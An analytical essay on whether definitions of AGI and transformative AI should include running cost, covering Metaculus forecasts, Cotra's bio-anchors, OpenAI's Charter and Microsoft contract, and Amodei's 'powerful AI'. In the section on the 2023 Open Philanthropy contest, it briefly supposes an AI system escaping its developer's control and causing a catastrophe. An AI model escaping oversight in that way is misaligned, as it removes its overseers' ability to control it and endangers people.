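Metaculus leaves price out of its definition of whole brain emulation and covers it in a separate question. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to behave as the brain would. *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) covers only the date, estimated as November 2073. *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* covers the cost of running that emulation for one subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulation experiences it. An emulation running at double speed would experience two subjective hours in one clock hour, so the cost per subjective hour can be fairly compared with an hourly wage.

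In June 2026 the median forecast was $5,306 an hour, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about $90 to $236,000. An older copy of the question on Metaculus shows an 8.8% chance that the cost would exceed $1 billion an hour.

A reader can compare this forecast with any wage. Since there is a 25% chance that the cost is below $90, the chance that the first emulation would be cheaper than a $120-an-hour software engineer must be a little over one in four. If Metaculus had asked instead for the date of the first emulation that costs no more than a human worker, a late forecast could have meant either that forecasters doubted the science or that they expected the computing to be expensive. With two questions, we can see that they expect a long wait for any emulation and have very little idea what it will cost.

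The price forecast itself deserves little weight because it comes from 41 people, most of whom probably don't expect to see the question settled. However, a rough calculation from 2026 gives a similar price. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, mainly to hold the state of the brain's synapses in memory, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times normal speed. If the price is for an hour of clock time, a subjective hour at top speed would cost $4,000 to $16,000. Hardware will presumably be much cheaper by 2073.

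The same approach would work for the general AI question. Metaculus could keep the four tests and add a question about what an hour of human-equivalent work will cost from the first system that passes them. But people tend to quote the date and forget the rest. Someone who hears that forecasters expect AGI in 2030 may well assume that it will be cheap enough to take their job, unless they also look up the cost forecast.

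### Passing the tests and doing the job

The obvious objection to ability-only definitions is that a system could pass the tests and still be useless at work. Metaculus's tests are easy to criticize on these grounds because the conversation lasts only two hours, and the exam questions and programming problems are short. A system might do well on all of them, and build the car, without being able to remember what its manager told it last week or keep a project going for a month.

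A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, addresses this worry. It will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that settles the Metaculus question an AGI. In April 2026, the market's probability that the tests would turn out to be too weak was 76%. Few people had traded, so this figure reflects little more than a handful of opinions, though they are probably right.

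The fault is in the choice of tests, though, so a price limit wouldn't correct it. If Metaculus set a limit of $25 an hour, the forgetful system could still qualify by running for that price or less. To exclude it, Metaculus would need a harder test, such as a month in a real job with a real manager, and that test could allow any budget. Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers most human professions, has no cost condition, and a machine that met it would have plenty of ability to be useful.

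People who design ability tests mostly accept that the choice of tests is a problem. Another of Morris and colleagues' principles is to use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than the usual benchmarks. They also warn that a system may do worse in practice than on a test. They rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people, but think it may have been only Competent in ordinary use, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

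The choice of tests probably also explains much of the difference between forecasts. Metaculus's forecast of 2030 is 20 years earlier than the experts' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The survey's limit on cost is loose, but its ability test is far more demanding than Metaculus's because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

If "useful" means worth buying, no test of ability can answer the objection, however realistic it is, because ability tests don't measure cost. The $1,000-an-hour system could complete a month's trial at a software company without a mistake, and the company would still be right to cancel the contract and hire eight engineers for less.

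## Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, wrote a definition of transformative AI in 2016. Under this definition, AI can count as transformative in three ways, only one of which has a cost condition.

Holden Karnofsky's first definition of transformative AI, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends only on the AI's impact, not on its cost or capabilities. Karnofsky based it on a question that Open Philanthropy asks about any cause, which is how large an effect it could have. For US policy, the answer had been changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Karnofsky saw a serious possibility that AI's effect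 could be much larger.

Most people who read this definition pictured too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much more modest. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. People usually associate the third with computers, so AI that mattered only as much as computers have would fall well short of the definition.

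### Three ways to qualify

Karnofsky thought the first definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one, which counts AI as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

| Route | What qualifies | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Science | AI that could do everything human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop a technology that later gets the main credit for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | None |
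| Jobs | AI that can do, without help, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages | "In the same range" as employing people |
| AI-centered technology | Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology based on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition | None |

Karnofsky gives two reasons for including the jobs route, and only the first depends on cost. AI that could do so much of the world's work at a cost comparable to human labor would probably be enough to bring about a major economic transformation. It would also probably be far better than people in some fields, and so likely to qualify by another route.

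He doesn't explain why the other routes have no cost condition, but the most likely reason is that they don't need one. Both require a technology that ends up driving a transition, so one that is too expensive to have that effect doesn't qualify. The jobs route requires only that AI be able to do the work, so without a limit on cost it would include a system that could do every job in the world but was too expensive for anyone to use.

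Research also differs from work such as payroll because its results can be reused. If inventing a much better battery takes 10,000 hours of research, an AI that costs $1,000 an hour would do it for $10 million, compared with $1.2 million for people who cost $120 an hour. The extra cost hardly matters if every battery factory can then use the design. But each firm's payroll has to be done again every month, so an employer who used the AI for it would pay about eight times as much every month.

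This argument is weaker for surveillance. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that reduces the labor needed to interpret large amounts of data. A government that wanted to monitor every phone call in a country would care a lot about the cost per call. Still, a human listener's wage would be a poor limit on that cost, since the government might pay more for a system that runs continuously and never leaks information.

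The jobs route has a looser cost limit than Katja Grace's surveys, where machines have to be cheaper than workers. "In the same range" presumably allows AI to cost somewhat more than a worker. It can't plausibly include the $1,000-an-hour system, at least for an engineer's work, but that system could still qualify through the science route.

The jobs test and the wage test can also give different results. Suppose a world has 100 workers, of whom 20 earn $100,000 a year and 80 earn $10,000. The 20 receive 71% of all wages. An AI that could do only their jobs, at $50 an hour, would pass the wage test even though it couldn't do the other 80% of jobs. The list of tasks is probably fixed at 2016 to keep the target from moving. If AI took over half of today's work and people moved on to new kinds of work, AI might never pass a test based on the jobs people held at the time.

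Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one. Governments might ban a cheap system that could do most jobs, in which case it would meet the detailed definition by the jobs route but change nothing, and so fail the broad one. Or AI might cause a new industrial revolution by working alongside human scientists without being able to replace them, which would satisfy the broad definition but none of the three routes in the detailed one.

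He also intended "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than AGI, superintelligence or HLMI (in Müller and Bostrom's sense), because systems that met those definitions would likely satisfy the jobs route. But none of the three definitions, as he quotes them, has a cost condition, so a very expensive system could meet any of them and still fail the jobs route.

### Tenfold growth and the virtual worker

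In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She described the report as a work in progress that didn't represent the organisation's institutional view.

Cotra measured "comparable to the industrial revolution" as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. She told Gus Docker (2022), in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% afterwards. It is now 2% to 3%, so transformative AI would raise it to between 20% and 30%. An economy growing at 3% a year is 34% larger after a decade, while one growing at 30% is nearly 14 times as large.

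Cotra's test is whether the systems would speed up growth tenfold if their developers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever that was profitable. The speedup doesn't have to happen, so the systems would still count if a government took the best ones for military purposes instead. The test sets no limit on price, but price affects where the systems would be profitable to use. An expensive system would pass only if using it in the few jobs worth its price were enough to speed up growth tenfold.

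Cotra's test is narrower than Karnofsky's definition in one respect. AI that was useful only for surveillance or weapons might change who rules the world without speeding up economic growth. Such AI could meet Karnofsky's definition by the AI-centered route but fail Cotra's test.

In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, objected that a definition based on impact leaves it unclear what the AI is like. Cotra agreed this was a drawback. She said the definition was meant to avoid arguments about whether the AI would be a single program or could feel love, and that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures when thinking about strategy.

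One of Cotra's pictures of transformative AI was a virtual human that could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, cheaply and quickly as the worker. Cotra believed that such a system would be transformative if someone trained it today, but called it "sufficient if not quite necessary". A model could still be transformative if it had gaps in its abilities, was far better than people at some things and was somewhat less capable overall.

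In this definition, being about as cheap as a worker is part of one clear example of transformative AI, whereas the expert surveys make cost a requirement. Systems that don't resemble the example can also qualify. Cotra noted in her report that HLMI is a stronger condition than transformative AI, which could consist of machines that only complement human workers.

By 2022 she had moved further from the virtual human as a benchmark. She told Docker that AI that was good at software engineering might be enough to be transformative, even if it couldn't learn new things as efficiently as people do. If it made AI research ten times as fast, ten years of remaining research would take one. This lower bar was the biggest reason her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040.

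### Affordable training and cheap running

Cotra forecast when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, rather than forecasting the growth directly. A transformative model is a single model that would transform the world if many copies of it were running. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes the question as when training will be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it".

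In Cotra's forecast, training a transformative model counts as affordable even if only one very rich buyer could pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she combined falling prices for computation, more efficient algorithms and a growing willingness to spend, which she capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is $300 billion for one training run. This is a very different standard of affordability from that of an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk.

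A model that someone can afford to train isn't necessarily cheap to run, but in Cotra's framework it very nearly has to be. For models built like today's neural networks, she estimates the computation for training as

*F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

*F* is the number of basic arithmetic operations that the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. *H* is the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The last term is the number of rounds of length *H* that training requires. It grows with *P*, the number of adjustable values in the model, at a rate set by the constants *K* and α.

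*H* is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. If a model gets feedback every second on whether it predicted the next word correctly, *H* is about 1. If feedback comes only after an hour of work, *H* is 3,600, and training takes 3,600 times as much computation for the same number of rounds of feedback.

The computation needed to run the finished model at human speed depends only on *F*. Cotra's central estimate for *F* is about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. Her estimate for training, even with short rounds of feedback, centres on about 10<sup>32</sup> operations. Dividing this by *F* gives 10<sup>16</sup> subjective seconds, or about 317 million years, of the model's work. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* similarly estimates that the computers used to train a system developed around 2036 could run several hundred million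 copies of it for about a year each.

If the training run cost $300 billion and the same computing power could run 300 million copies for a year, each copy would cost about $1,000 a year, or 11 cents an hour running around the clock. If training cost less, the copies would be cheaper still. Cotra could forecast affordable training while picturing a worker as cheap as a person because, in her framework, running the model would cost far less than most wages by the time anyone could pay to train it.

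The calculation assumes that a model does an hour of human work with about an hour of brain-like computation. Inference-time scaling breaks that assumption. If the model needed 10,000 times as much computation to reach a professional's standard, its work would cost a little over $1,000 an hour at the same prices. On the date Cotra forecast, a developer could afford to train a system that could do the virtual human's work, but the system would be too expensive for most employers to use. Her forecast is therefore a better guide to when somebody might build such a system than to when it would compete with workers for ordinary jobs.

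### The 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy later used a definition of AGI that applied the cost condition to nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) took AGI to mean something like AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do these tasks at "roughly human cost or less". The contest offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that influenced the organisation's views on how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

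This definition of AGI is much harder to meet than the jobs route in Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI. It requires AI to do "nearly all" valuable tasks, rather than tasks that account for the majority of jobs or half of wages, and it has no separate route for science or weapons. It also requires that the AI be affordable to train and that running it cost about as much as employing a person. A system that transformed science but cost five times a scientist's salary to run could have been transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition, but it wouldn't be AGI under this one.

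The condition can greatly change a forecast. One contest essay put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, partly because of how much such AGI would cost to run.

Schukraft and Favaloro didn't want entrants to interpret the definition too strictly. In the footnote that gave it, they called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and said they were actually interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI. They welcomed essays about related concepts, including transformative AI, human-level AI and PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological progress.

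The footnote was a sensible precaution because the literal definition fits that interest badly. Suppose a system costing three times as much as human researchers escaped its developer's control in 2040 and caused a catastrophe. Under the contest's literal definition, AGI wouldn't have arrived, and the catastrophe wouldn't count towards the second question either. How much danger a system could pose at that price is a separate question, and a funder worried about catastrophe wouldn't want the definition to settle it. Karnofsky's three routes suit the purpose better because an expensive system can still qualify through its effects.

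### "A comparably profound transformation"

Another definition from this period counts AGI as having arrived if cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor, or if AI powers "a comparably profound transformation". This wording is Beckstead's, from the Future Fund's announcement of September 2022. It could easily be misattributed to Open Philanthropy, especially as Schukraft and Favaloro called their contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's.

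The version with "or" comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between November 2022 and February 2023 among people who had taken part in its tournament on existential risks. The rewording drops the price of $25 an hour and slightly changes the logic. Beckstead required AI to power a transformation as large as the one that cheap labor would bring. Under the survey's version, cheap AI that could replace everyone would be enough, even if a worldwide ban kept employers from using it.

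The same survey defined transformative AI only by economic growth, as any scenario in which world GDP in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers.

| Respondents | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 or 59 experts of all kinds | 25% | 16% | 10% |
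| 23 domain experts | 20% | 15% | 5% |

If cheap replacements for human labor would almost certainly cause very fast growth, the figures in the first two columns should be close, as they are for domain experts. But the superforecasters' figure for AGI is more than three times their figure for transformative AI. Many of them probably doubted that cheap AI labor would have the effect Cotra expected, even though the 15% threshold is lower than hers, or thought the growth would come after 2070.

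The last two columns describe the same event, and the last one allows 30 more years for it to happen, so its probabilities should be at least as high. Instead, they are lower in every group, falling from 15% to 5% among domain experts. Some respondents must have given inconsistent answers, probably because they reacted to the name "transformative AI" more than to the growth figure that defined it. Forecasters asked about "AGI" may well react to the name more than to a cost condition in the same way.

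## Company charters and contracts

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, contains the best-known company definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Although OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" for its mission, nothing in the Charter limits what an AGI may cost to train or run.

The definition also requires a system to outperform people, so one that only matched them wouldn't qualify. The word "most" allows some gaps, though OpenAI doesn't explain whether to count jobs, hours or wages. The definition doesn't limit "work" to things a person can do at a computer, so a system that could do every office job might still not qualify because it couldn't build a house or care for a patient.

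### Two readings of "outperform"

On one reading, "economically valuable" only specifies which work counts, namely the work people get paid for, and a system outperforms people if it does that work better. If the $1,000-an-hour system became better than professionals at most paid work, including physical work, it would be an AGI on this reading, even if nobody paid to use it.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, reads the phrase this way and objects that OpenAI has removed everything without a market price, such as playing with your child, from the meaning of intelligence. Vallor says an intelligent machine now only has to produce valuable outputs at a higher rate and average quality than a person does. Both criteria measure performance rather than price.

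On the other reading, "outperform" already includes doing the work more cheaply. Work has economic value because someone gains by paying for it. A machine that uses $1,000 of computing to do $120 worth of engineering wastes $880, and an economist might reasonably deny that it has outperformed the engineer at economically valuable work.

The first reading is probably right. People don't usually mention price when they say that one surgeon outperforms another. Katja Grace and colleagues had already used the phrase "better and more cheaply" in their 2016 survey, so OpenAI could have used similar words if it had wanted a cost condition. Its other descriptions of AGI don't have one either. *The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman and Sutskever wrote when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, replaces "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems" and keeps the rest. Two later descriptions leave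 out economics altogether. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and in a court filing of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called AGI artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans".

The Charter's promise to help a rival also makes more sense without a cost condition. If a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI said it worried that a race would leave no time for safety precautions. Suppose a rival were one year from a system that outperformed people at most work and five years from making it affordable. If AGI had to be affordable, OpenAI could keep racing for another three years, during the period the promise was meant to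 cover.

These questions could be left open while the definition appeared only in a statement of principles, but they mattered much more once a contract used nearly the same words.

### The agreement with Microsoft

In July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build computing systems with it. Microsoft got access to OpenAI's technology in return, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI described what it would license as its "pre-AGI technologies". Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

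Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from the trial, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

This definition matches the Charter's, except that "systems" has become "a system". The change could matter, because "systems" might cover a thousand specialised programs that together outperform people at most work, while "a system" suggests that one program has to do it all. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a thousand programs under one interface are a system. Neither definition mentions cost.

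Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI had a system that outperformed people at most work but cost $1,000 an hour, and that its cost fell below human wages in 2030. Microsoft's rights would end in 2028 if the definition of AGI required only ability, but in 2030 if it also required the system to be cheaper than people. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to prefer a cost condition, and OpenAI had a reason to oppose one.

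Before October 2025, OpenAI also had the sole power to determine when it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reports, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The vague definition was a problem because OpenAI could have freed itself from its largest partner by interpreting the term loosely.

### A test of $100 billion in profits

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had made the definition more concrete. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it gave to investors.

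The figure may come from the limits that OpenAI's early investors had accepted on their returns, and it probably has nothing to do with human ability. *Musk v Altman*, an unofficial digest of the court record, lists the targets for Microsoft: $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, and other early investors could account for the rest. If so, the test was a way to stop OpenAI from ending the deal before its technology could earn enough to repay its investors.

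An investor could sensibly want that, but it is a strange way to define AGI. According to the same digest, the $60 billion target was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. After two increases, it would be $86.4 billion, and the total would be more than $118 billion. If the profit test followed those targets, AGI would have become harder to achieve each year without any change in what machines or people could do.

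The test does bring in cost, though indirectly. Suppose OpenAI sells *Q* hours of AI work at a price of *p* an hour, each hour costs *c* to run, and training and other fixed costs come to *F*. Then

profit = *Q* × (*p* − *c*) − *F*

Customers won't normally pay more than the wage of a person who could do the same work, so the hourly price *p* can't be much higher than that wage. If the running cost *c* is higher than the wage, OpenAI loses money on every hour it sells. A system that costs $1,000 an hour to run and does the work of $120-an-hour engineers would lose at least $880 an hour. If the running cost fell to $50 and OpenAI charged $100, it would make $50 an hour. To earn $100 billion before fixed costs, it would then need to sell 2 billion hours, or a million working years.

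For work that people can also do, a profit test therefore implies a cost condition. This condition is stricter than the limits on running cost in most definitions, because the profits also have to cover training. But the price *p* depends on competition as well as wages. If three other companies sold equally good systems, they might push the price down to $51, and OpenAI would need to sell 100 billion hours to make the same profit. OpenAI would then be further from AGI under its contract, even though the world would have more AGI-like systems at lower prices.

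Human wages don't limit the price of work that people can't do. A hypothetical model that can only design medicines might cost OpenAI $1,000 an hour to run. If OpenAI ran it for 10 million hours, at a cost of $10 billion, and earned $110 billion from the drugs, it would make $100 billion, ignoring training and other costs. The model would still cost far more per hour than a chemist and be unable to do any other work.

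This narrow product would have counted as AGI only if the contract's profit test was sufficient on its own. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The words "only when" in The Information's report also suggest that the profits were necessary but not sufficient. If so, the medicine model would not have met the definition despite its profits. The popular summary of the agreement, that AGI simply meant $100 billion in profit, is probably wrong.

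OpenAI might build a system that outperforms people at everything and give it away, which would fit the Charter's aim of benefiting all of humanity. If the contract required actual profits, the system would never count as AGI, because it would earn nothing. It might still qualify under the phrase "ability to generate", since OpenAI could have charged for it. But then somebody would have to estimate the profits OpenAI could have made, and the $100 billion figure would lose much of the precision that made it attractive.

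The same phrase also affects when OpenAI could claim AGI. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Requiring actual profits would have delayed the claim until well into the 2030s on almost any forecast of the technology, whereas a test of the ability to earn them could have allowed it as soon as OpenAI had a system and persuasive financial projections.

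### From an expert panel to fixed dates

The companies changed the arrangement twice more. The table shows how the role of AGI shrank.

| Agreement | How the companies would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides, using nearly the Charter's wording | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | A test of about $100 billion in potential profits | Microsoft's rights |
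| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, the revenue share and, until 2030 at the latest, access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No procedure announced | No payments; the license and revenue share have fixed end dates |

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration, but the panel would still need a definition to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't said who would serve on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't agree on a definition either. In February 2026, when new funding and partners raised questions about the deal, OpenAI and Microsoft said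 that its terms hadn't changed. Willison quotes them as adding that the contractual definition of AGI was also unchanged, but the quotation doesn't show whether that definition included the profit test.

According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue and would stop once the panel verified AGI. On revenue of $50 billion a year, the payments would come to $10 billion. To reach a verdict, the few experts on the panel might have had to decide whether "outperform" includes price.

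OpenAI and Microsoft had already begun to avoid the question of whether a system counts as AGI. The October agreement extended Microsoft's license to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, it had to observe limits on computing power, which are much easier to check than whether a machine outperforms humans.

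OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal further on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The revenue share now runs through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and has a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but loses exclusivity. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, which seems right, since a date and a cap now limit the payments, as the definition of AGI used to. For these payments, it no longer matters to Microsoft's investors whether a $1,000-an-hour system counts as AGI.

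The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced no ruling on what AGI means, or on whether expensive AI can outperform humans at economically valuable work. Musk, who had invested $38 million in OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. AGI was central to that mission, but The Information reported before the closing arguments that the term had "eluded direct discussion" in court. The judge told the jury that the case was about broken promises and barred both sides from going into detail on AGI's risks. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI on May 18 because Musk had filed too late.

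### The April 2026 principles

The day before the amended deal, OpenAI published a new set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and writes of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, but he doesn't define either term.

Cost does appear in the principles, as something for OpenAI to reduce. Altman argues that for everyone to share in the prosperity from AI, companies need to build huge amounts of infrastructure and develop technology that makes it much cheaper. He gives this as a reason why OpenAI is buying so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small. This fits the reading that AGI, as the Charter defines it, can be expensive. If AGI were cheap by definition, OpenAI would have less need for a separate plan to make it cheap, though it might still want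 to push the price far below wages.

heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the principles with the Charter and finds less emphasis on AGI and more on who will hold power and share in the gains. Euronews (2026) picks out Altman's view that society has to deal with "each successive level of AI capability". If AI arrives in a series of levels and society adapts to each one, much less depends on which level gets the name AGI.

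It isn't clear how much force the Charter still has. Altman doesn't mention or withdraw it, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The principles don't repeat the promise to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. Altman promises to be open about when and why the company's operating principles change, so the Charter's definition probably still stands, though OpenAI now seems to rely on it less.

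### Amodei's millions of copies

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* for the level of AI that worries him. The essay, which Fortune (2026) dates to January 2026, repeats word for word a definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. None of these criteria limits its cost, but Amodei adds that the resources used to train the model can run "millions of instances of it", and that it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

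This condition concerns quantity, which suits Amodei's purpose for the term. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. Four of his five worries concern questions such as whether this hypothetical country is hostile, or whether a dictator could use it to seize power. These depend heavily on its numbers and speed, and hardly at all on the wages of the people it might replace. Only his worry about economic disruption, which includes mass unemployment, depends directly on how the price of AI compares with that of human labor.

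In practice, however, a system that met the condition would almost certainly be cheap to run, like the transformative model in Cotra's forecast. Suppose the computers that trained it cost $40 billion a year and could run just one million copies, each at ten times human speed. The copies would do nearly 88 billion hours of human work a year, at about 46 cents an hour. For that work to cost $1,000 an hour, the computers would have to cost about $88 trillion a year. No company could pay that, so the $1,000-an-hour system can't be powerful AI in Amodei's sense, regardless of its abilities.

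(Inference-time scaling could raise the 46 cents a great deal, as it could the running cost in Cotra's forecast.)

A system can also be cheap and still fail the condition. If a very efficient training method needed only 10,000 chips, and each chip could run one copy of the model at ten times human speed for $3 an hour, an hour of human work would cost 30 cents, far below any professional's wage. The system would easily meet most cost conditions, but the training chips could run only 10,000 copies, well short of "millions". Its owner could still get a country of geniuses within a month by renting more chips.

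Copies that are cheap to run may not be cheap for employers to use. Amodei's condition concerns how many copies a developer can run, and the developer decides what to do with them. It might sell no access at all if it thought that a million copies working on its next model were worth more than anything employers would pay. The condition would then be met, at a running cost of 46 cents an hour, without the copies replacing any workers.

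## Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

One reason to include cost in a definition of AGI is that employers won't replace a worker with a machine that costs more. Another reason, which doesn't depend on the labor market, is that efficiency may be part of intelligence. With unlimited computation, a program can solve a problem by trying every possible answer until one works. Its answers may be as good as an expert's, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. If intelligence means achieving a lot with few resources, a definition of AGI that allows any budget leaves out part of intelligence.

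### A measure with no limit on computing

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence rests on the opposite view. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings, acts and receives rewards. Their formula turns this into a single number:

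Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent is *π*, and *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

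Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million. To score well, an agent has to succeed in most simple environments and many complex ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess.

The formula doesn't measure how much the agent computes. An agent that chooses a move in a second gets the same score as one that takes a billion years to choose the same move, since the environment waits for the next action. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Before it acts, AIXI considers every environment it might be in and every possible future.

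Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every machine has to cope with them, so the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to think it more intelligent than the person.

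The "superfluous" part of this argument is too hasty, because even though all real machines have limits, one may need a million times as much computing as another to do the same thing. The rat example is harder to answer, though people's ordinary judgments vary. If two students hand in the same perfect exam, one after an hour and the other after a year of trying every possible answer, most teachers would think the first student more intelligent.

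The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence. They "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. (A table that covered every message of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, would need about 10<sup>143</sup> entries. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.)

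They do think efficiency matters to engineers, and say a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation. One kind of efficiency also raises an agent's score on their measure, because an agent that learns quickly from past observations will usually collect more reward than one that keeps repeating its mistakes.

### Working with too little

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that the definition is meant to describe systems in realistic situations. Any real system has finite hardware, which limits how much data it can hold and how fast it can process that data.

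A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the best move for every position never lacks the knowledge or time to choose a move, so its perfect play wouldn't show intelligence in Wang's sense. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, wouldn't qualify either, because it never runs short of computing power.

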